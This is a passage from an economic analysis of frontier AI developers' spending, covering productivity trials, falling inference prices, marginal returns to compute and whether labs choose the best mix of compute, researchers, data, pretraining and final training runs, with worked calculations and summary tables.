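The estimate is very imprecise, however. Its p-value of about 0.31 implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute. Merali assigned people to models at random, so better workers were not systematically given better models. But training compute was not randomized across models, and 13 models provide little evidence about its separate effect, even with hundreds of participants.

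The same weakness affects the split between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year across the models, which at the estimated slope accounts for 4.8 percentage points of an 8.3% annual improvement. Merali attributes the other 3.5 points to algorithmic progress. The paper's discussion reports this as a 58% to 42% split, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%. Given the interval above, compute's share could be anywhere from below zero to above 100%. The compute regression also omits release date, so it may overstate compute's share.

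The results for quality are clearer. Merali had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone, and each tenfold increase in compute raised their average grade by 0.51 points. The best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. But people working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

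The return to training compute thus depends on how customers use a model. A larger training run would have benefited a company that accepted the model's work unchanged, but would only have saved time for one whose staff reworked every draft. Accepting work unchanged is risky on longer jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for employees.

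Newer models also saved more time on analysis and writing (10.7% a year) than on tasks with several steps and outside tools (4.8% a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Participants used a simple chat window with little access to tools, so the trial probably understates what current agents would contribute to the multi-step tasks.

Merali extends the results to the American economy and predicts a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI by labour's 57% share of costs and by a 175% rise in productivity. But the method requires the cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does the same task for 64% less. With that figure, the predicted gain is about 7%.

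### Do better models attract more use?

Trials measure the benefit to a user, but a developer also needs to know whether customers will choose the better model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) examines how business customers used its large reasoning models. Between April and November, weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

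OpenAI then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. For each, it measured how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, and how much the share of requests going to frontier models grew. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69.

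OpenAI studied its own customers with its own benchmark, and it has a commercial interest in showing that better models sell. Those customers had already chosen OpenAI, so the study can't show whether an improvement draws customers from rivals. Requests also don't measure revenue. Changes in prices or default settings could have moved customers to the larger models.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

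Customers who don't need the latest model can buy the same performance for much less each year. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate how fast the price falls, using the cheapest model that reaches a given score on each of five benchmarks. Hindustan Times reports their main result as a fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

*The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, compares the cost of two models on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 75%, apparently after an adjustment for guessing, at $0.30 per question. The later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, 1/750 of the price.

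The price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter after two years, which is equivalent to 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Tom's Hardware reads this as a possible sign that AI progress is slowing. Hindustan Times instead says that price declines slow as each capability ages, a pattern that would repeat whenever a better model appeared.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they price different things.

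| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier series | A million tokens from a model of fixed performance | 9–900× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Running a set of benchmarks at a fixed score | 73× (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Reaching a fixed score on a benchmark | 13× |

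Price per token can mislead, because a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them. Measuring the price of the whole task avoids this problem, but the results can still be unstable. A weighted average of Ruiloba Portilla's trends shows prices falling 32,000-fold a year, but only 27-fold after excluding the one performance level distorted by the unusually expensive o1 model.

Prices may also fall faster than production costs. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a developer can charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues reduce the effect of such premiums by looking only at open models, which any company can run and sell. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. They also find that the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models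 are larger and reason for longer.

A developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of inference, because every answer needs new computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, a capability that is ten times too expensive today would become affordable in about 11 months. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, it would take 12 to 17 months.

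### Why revenue per dollar of compute is an average

Dividing revenue by the compute bill gives an average over all the chips a developer pays for. To decide whether to rent more, the developer needs the revenue from the next dollar:

marginal return = revenue elasticity × revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's revenue of about $1.72 per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026 is an average. An additional dollar of compute would bring in the same amount only if the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute were 1. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would bring in $0.52. The elasticity would have to be at least 0.58 for the added revenue in that quarter to cover the additional dollar, before any other costs.

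The marginal return can also be far above the average. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on serving and $7 billion on research, and earns $18 billion, an average of $1.80 per dollar spent. Another dollar of serving compute could earn $6 at current prices if customers are waiting for capacity, but it earns nothing if the servers already have room to spare. Another dollar of research compute also earns nothing this year, though it might earn a large return once a better model comes out.

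A developer could measure the return to compute used for serving a model by raising usage limits for randomly chosen customers, then comparing the extra revenue with the extra chip time. Research compute would be harder to test this way, because its return depends on models the developer has not yet released and on what rivals charge when those models come out.

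## Do developers spend on the right mix of inputs?

Even if a developer can't yet tell how much its next dollar of research compute will earn, it can ask whether spending that dollar on another input would achieve more.

### A test based on spending

Using 1% more compute adds 1% to the compute bill and raises output by a%, where a is the compute elasticity. The last dollar spent on compute therefore adds

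a × output / spending on compute

For labour, with an elasticity of b, the last dollar adds b × output / spending on labour. At the cheapest mix the two amounts are equal, so

b/a = spending on labour / spending on compute

Output cancels out, and the test doesn't require constant returns to scale.

Douglas and Verstyuk use elasticities of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1,000 million on research compute. The return to a dollar of labour, relative to a dollar of compute, would then be

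(0.8/700) / (0.2/1,000) = 5.7

On these numbers, OpenAI had far too few researchers. The most productive split of its $1.7 billion would have been $1.36 billion for staff and $340 million for compute, which would have produced 37% more research.

However, both spending figures are too narrow. The salary figure excludes $4.4 billion of stock compensation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that the $1 billion for research compute is amortised, meaning that OpenAI spread the expense over several years, and that OpenAI reportedly spent another $3 billion on "compute to train models". Epoch AI assumes amortisation over two years and estimates total R&D compute at about $5 billion. Subtracting $0.5 billion for final training runs leaves $4.5 billion. The table shows the return to a dollar of labour divided by the return to a dollar of compute for each choice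 of spending figures.

| Labour cost | Research compute of $1.0 billion | Research compute of $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries only, $0.7 billion | 5.7 | 26 |
| Salaries and stock, $5.1 billion | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Counting stock but leaving compute at $1 billion reverses the conclusion. Correcting both figures still leaves a gap of 3.5 in favour of hiring. The labour costs also cover all of OpenAI's staff. If only half of the pay went to researchers, every entry would double.

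The test also assumes that a developer can hire more staff at the going wage. If a 1% pay rise attracts 2% more staff, and the developer has to give the rise to everyone, each extra dollar of wages for new staff costs $1.50 in total. That cuts the gap from 5.7 to 3.8. To close the gap, a 1% pay rise would have to attract only 0.2% more staff, which is hard to believe of companies whose headcount has doubled or tripled in a year. But competition for staff is intense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the richest developers often poach researchers from each other, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

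The elasticities are less reliable than the spending figures. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated the labour elasticity of 0.8 by dividing pay by value added in the American "scientific research and development services" industry. Their data are from 2017, before large language models existed, and the industry covers far more than AI. Value added also excludes services that a firm buys, including rented chips. A lab that spends $80 million on payroll, $20 million on its own equipment and $100 million on rented compute has a payroll share of 80% by this measure, although labour is only 40% of its costs. With elasticities of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute, the original gap of 5.7 disappears.

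Douglas and Verstyuk then got 0.2 for compute by subtracting 0.8 from 1, which assumes constant returns to scale. They point out that other inputs, such as energy, may account for part of the remainder, so 0.2 could be too high, but if returns to scale are increasing, it could be far too low. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which implies an elasticity of 0.7. Using that figure with 0.8 for labour and the corrected spending figures lowers the ratio from 3.5 to almost exactly 1. One offhand guess can't establish that OpenAI had the right mix, but the apparent mistake would disappear with small changes to the assumptions.

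### Why cost shares can't reveal a mistake

Even with perfect accounts, the calculation would compare one set of spending shares with another. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that research firms had already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs, and estimated the elasticities from those firms' payrolls. The gap of 5.7 therefore means only that OpenAI spent a smaller share of its budget on salaries than American research firms did in 2017.

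Taking the elasticities from OpenAI's own accounts instead would give 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, and the ratio would be 1. The ratio would still be 1 if OpenAI had spent 99% of its budget on chips, because this method assumes there is no misallocation and so cannot detect any.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate the growth of research effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. They argue that even if a developer doesn't minimise its costs, its spending still reveals what it believes each input adds. This is reasonable, but a test for misallocation should detect developers whose beliefs are mistaken.

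The assumption can also distort estimates of research returns. Suppose compute and labour each have a true elasticity of 0.5, but a lab spends 80% of its budget on compute. In a year when compute grows fourfold and staff double, research effort grows 2.8-fold. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending gives 3.5-fold growth instead, so the estimated return to research effort is 17% too low.

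A useful test needs elasticities from somewhere other than the budget. Training experiments provide them for model size and training tokens.

### Model size against training tokens

DeepMind's Gopher, announced in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A few months later, Hoffmann and colleagues presented Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60% for Gopher.

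Adding 1% to either parameters or tokens adds about 1% to training compute, so their effects on the loss can be compared directly. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that, at Gopher's mix, 1% more tokens would have reduced the loss 2.8 times as much as 1% more parameters. At Chinchilla's mix, the two effects are almost equal. The formula also implies that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

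This is the clearest known misallocation in the field, and it would not have shown up in DeepMind's accounts. Developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling law, which favoured larger models, and learned from better experiments that it was wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* lists the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's as one reason models later shrank.

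Chinchilla's ratio minimises the cost of training, but a popular model can use far more compute after training than during it. Hao and Merrill (2026) include the costs of both training and serving when they analyse a developer that maximises profit by choosing its model's size, the number of training tokens and how many tokens to sell. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and serving it takes 2N operations per token. But they assume that parameters and training tokens work only in fixed proportions, so heavier use can't change the best ratio between them.

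Combining their costs with the Chinchilla formula removes that restriction. If customers use S tokens, 1% more parameters adds 1% to both the training and the serving bill, while 1% more training tokens adds 1% only to the training bill. The cheapest way to reach a given loss then satisfies

(α·A/N^α) / (β·B/D^β) = 1 + S/(3D)

With no customers, the right-hand side is 1, which gives Chinchilla's rule. With customers it is larger, so the developer should accept a higher size penalty in return for a lower data penalty. The table applies this to the earlier example, a model with 73 billion parameters. All the models in the table reach the same loss, and the last column compares the compute for training and serving each one with what the 73-billion-parameter model would need.

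| Tokens served | Best number of parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1× | – |
| 10 trillion | 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1.3× | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 2.8× | 61% |

The developer in the last row has cut its total compute by more than half, even though nearly two thirds of its training compute would look wasted if we considered only training.

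The exact model sizes are uncertain. The last row uses about 600 training tokens per parameter, far above the range where the formula is reliable, and assumes that the developer can find 13 trillion tokens of fresh text. But the calculation treats all operations as equally expensive, and serving is often slower per operation, which makes small models even more attractive.

Hao and Merrill use their model mainly to judge whether total spending on training is growing too fast. They compare Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year with their own upper limits of 4.1-fold and 7.6-fold, which rest on different assumptions about customers. They conclude that growth this fast maximises profit only if customers' willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

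This comparison mixes units, because the fivefold growth is in operations and the limits are in dollars. Hao and Merrill assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending grows only about 3.65-fold a year, which is below both limits. Staying below the limits doesn't prove that the spending is profitable, since they are upper bounds. If hardware stopped improving, the limits would fall to 3-fold and 4.7-fold, and a developer that kept increasing training compute fivefold a year would exceed both.

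### Final runs against experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. No experiment has shown what share is best, but estimates of the return to research give a rough idea.

Suppose a developer wants as much effective compute as possible from its budget. Spending 1% more on the final run raises effective compute by 1%, while spending 1% more on experiments raises it by e% through better algorithms. The developer should then spend e times as much on experiments as on final runs, so OpenAI's split of roughly 90% on experiments and 10% on final runs would be right if e were 9. The highest estimate of the return to research effort in the section on growth accounting was 1.89, for language models, and experimental compute is only one part of that effort. Even if e were 1.89, final runs should take about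 35% of the budget.

This calculation leaves out the cost of serving the model, which is a major cost of large final runs because a larger training run usually produces a larger model. Suppose OpenAI's final runs cost $0.5 billion, its experiments $4.5 billion and serving $2 billion. Increasing the final run by 1% costs $5 million directly. If this also raises the number of parameters by 0.5%, the serving bill rises by $10 million. An e of only 3 would then justify the experiment budget.

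Some of the remaining gap may come from how spending is classified. Spending on synthetic data and unreleased models is counted outside final runs, but it can contribute directly to later models. Some experiments also aim to make models cheaper to serve, a benefit that effective training compute doesn't measure. The evidence weakly suggests that final runs should have been larger, but this conclusion depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured inside a frontier developer.

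Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Over 2025, OpenAI's projected spending on all R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become much better value than pretraining. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reasoning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for post-training, so an extra dollar spent on post-training would achieve about 100 times as much. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining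 and $2 million of post-training could match the original $202 million model.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that pretraining was no longer the best use of compute, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 at most problems.

A hundredfold gap between pretraining and post-training spending can't last long once developers notice it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would raise spending on it from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would no longer be cheap, and pretraining would be worth expanding again. McGrew himself later wrote that pretraining "isn't dead", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

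GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence of a mistake than Gopher is. OpenAI probably planned it before the new methods had matured, so the plan may have been sensible at the time. Epoch AI thinks that combining the new methods with a much larger model would have taken more time, experimental compute and post-training data than OpenAI had, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

Chips were scarce as well. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, which would have meant 10^27 operations for GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. At 40% utilisation, it would take roughly 320,000 H100s for 90 days, out of the about 500,000 chips he believes OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Using them for training would have meant giving up experiments and customers,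 which could be worth far more than the chips' rental price.

### Compute against researchers

The test on OpenAI's 2024 spending gave results ranging from a strong case for hiring to a slight case for buying chips. Other evidence is also divided. Inference Magazine argues that developers have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments, while a contributor to METR's speedrun study thought ideas were the bottleneck.

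Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed AI researchers about a future in which AI systems supply abundant research labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* concludes that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, but that AI labour could get much more out of limited compute, for example by designing better experiments or running them at smaller scale. These conclusions are weak evidence about the right mix of inputs today, because labour is far scarcer now than in the scenario.

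Even if a dollar of labour returned 5.7 times as much as a dollar of compute, how much money a developer should move from compute to labour would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. To close the gap, the developer would have to divide compute per researcher by 5.7^σ. Starting from OpenAI's reported spending of $1,000 million on compute and $700 million on labour, compute's share of the budget would fall from 59% to 37% if σ is 0.5, to 20% if σ is 1, and to 2% if σ is 2.58, one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Their other estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is close to zero, a small transfer would close the gap. The two estimates are therefore consistent with moving anything from a few million dollars to nearly $1 billion.

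Researchers' pay is some evidence that developers value them highly. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that most researchers at frontier developers earn about $1 million a year, and a few earn more than $30 million. For $30 million, a developer could rent about 1,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. A company that chooses the researcher must expect that person's ideas to be worth more than the experiments those chips could run, although it may also want to keep the researcher away from a rival.

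This also limits how useful average elasticities are to a manager. Doubling the payroll might mean hiring twice as many people of ordinary ability, or paying the same people twice as much to stay. These would have very different effects on research, but the spending test counts both as the same increase in labour.

### Compute against data

Developers rarely disclose what they spend on data, so outsiders can't compare data's share of spending with its elasticity. But they can use the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a developer would save by having more text.

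Suppose a balanced training run would cost $500 million, but the developer has only part of the text it needs and uses a larger model to compensate. The table shows the cost of reaching the same loss if the developer uses each token once.

| Text available, relative to the balanced run | Compute cost | Most the developer should pay to double its text |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $630 million | $130 million |
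| A quarter | $2.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

Text becomes extremely valuable as it runs short, but developers can delay this by repeating the text they have. Training on the same text for up to about four epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text, so the developer in the second row could use its text four times and spend little more than the original $500 million. Buying more ordinary web text is therefore worth little until the shortage is severe.

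Hao and Merrill reach the more extreme conclusion that cheaper chips should reduce a developer's spending on training if its stock of text is fixed. This again follows from their assumption of fixed proportions, under which the amount of text alone determines the best model size. In practice, developers can use spare compute to train on the same text repeatedly, combine several models or generate synthetic examples.

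Shortages of specialised data are a better reason to spend more. Epoch AI thinks a lack of high-quality post-training data helped limit the scale of GPT-5's training. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker who said that work up to GPT-4 was largely limited by compute, but that some later work was "much more data bound".

Neither account shows that OpenAI should have bought more data at the time. Experts need months to write good tasks, and a larger budget might not have produced enough before GPT-5's release. Ordering the tasks a year earlier might still have been worthwhile.

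### When the cheapest mix is the wrong target

The spending rule applies to a developer that can adjust its inputs freely, knows what they will produce and doesn't care when the results arrive. Frontier developers meet none of these conditions, so some departures from the rule are sensible.

Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Once a developer has to pay for a chip, using it for research costs only what the chip could have earned elsewhere. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, the developer should use it even for experiments that would not justify the rental price. A high ratio of compute to researchers may therefore reflect last year's forecast rather than a preference for chips.

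Compute has option value because a developer can move chips between research, training and serving as circumstances change. Suppose a dollar of compute normally produces 90 cents' worth of research, but there is a 20% chance that demand surges and it earns $2 from customers instead. Its expected value is 0.8 × $0.90 + 0.2 × $2, or $1.12, so it is worth buying even though it usually returns less than it costs. Researchers are harder to redeploy, although they may find new uses for the chips.

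A developer that releases a model first can charge more until competitors catch up. Chips are often available sooner than good researchers, so a developer in a hurry may pay a premium for chips even if hiring would be cheaper in the long run. OpenAI could have delayed GPT-5 to make it larger, but it might have lost customers to Anthropic in the meantime.

These explanations are plausible, but someone could use them to justify almost any budget after the fact. To tell whether they explain a budget better than poor decisions do, an outsider would need the developer's forecasts from the time, including how much demand it expected and what it thought a delay would cost.

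### Private and social returns

A mix of inputs that maximises a developer's profit may still be wrong for society. The social return includes the developer's own gain, which is the private return, plus the gains and losses of customers, competitors and everyone else.

Customers often gain more than they pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied benefits well above the developers' revenue, although people's answers to such questions may not match how they would spend their own money.

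Developers may capture little of that value. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5, after subtracting the cost of compute, was about 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for a typical software company. At that margin, OpenAI would need $30 billion of revenue to pay for the $9 billion it was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025, but its revenue that year was $13 billion. One year's revenue doesn't have to cover that spending, because research benefits later models, but the private return was uncertain.

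Knowledge that leaks to competitors widens the gap between private and social returns. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn which ideas work and skip many of the leader's failed experiments. They cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The leader ignores the benefit to such followers when it sets its research budget, so it may spend too little on experiments from society's point of view. The developer can keep the weights from a final training run secret, so this problem affects the mix of spending as well as the total.

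There is limited evidence that followers save on experiments. MiniMax used a larger share of its compute for final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if copying reduces the need for experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be only about 12%.

Developers may spend more than is best for society, partly because they compete. When a developer takes revenue from a rival, it gains without adding to the total benefit to society. Several companies may also run the same experiments in secret, and poaching a researcher may only move progress from one company to another. If haste or greater capability makes accidents and misuse more likely, people outside the companies bear part of the harm.

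Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 billion in profit, $6 billion of which comes at competitors' expense. Customers gain $3 billion more than they pay, and competitors save $2 billion by copying the developer's methods. The social return is $9 billion, slightly below the private return. If customers gained $6 billion instead, the social return would be $12 billion. Subtracting $4 billion for harm to outsiders would reduce that to $8 billion.

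Nobody has measured all of these amounts for a frontier model, so we can't tell from economic theory whether developers spend too much or too little overall. The case that they spend on the wrong mix is somewhat stronger, because each developer gains by letting competitors repeat its failed experiments, even though society would benefit if it shared the results.

| Margin | Evidence | Direction suggested | Confidence |
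|---|---|---|---|
| Model size against tokens, before Chinchilla | Training experiments; Gopher against Chinchilla | Smaller models, more tokens | High |
| Model size against tokens, for heavily used models | Chinchilla formula with serving costs added | Even smaller models, trained for longer | High for the direction, low for the amount |
| Pretraining against post-training, 2024–2025 | GPT-5 against GPT-4.5 | More post-training, until its returns fall | Medium |
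| Final runs against experiments | Spending at three developers; rough estimates of research returns | Larger final runs | Low |
| Compute against researchers | OpenAI's spending; elasticities from other industries; researchers' opinions | Unclear | Very low |
| Compute against ordinary text | Chinchilla formula; experiments with repeated text | Little need to buy more unless the shortage is severe | Medium |
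| Compute against specialised data | Reports of shortages in post-training | More data, ordered earlier | Low |
| Private against social mix | How easily competitors copy discoveries | More experiments, with results shared | Low |
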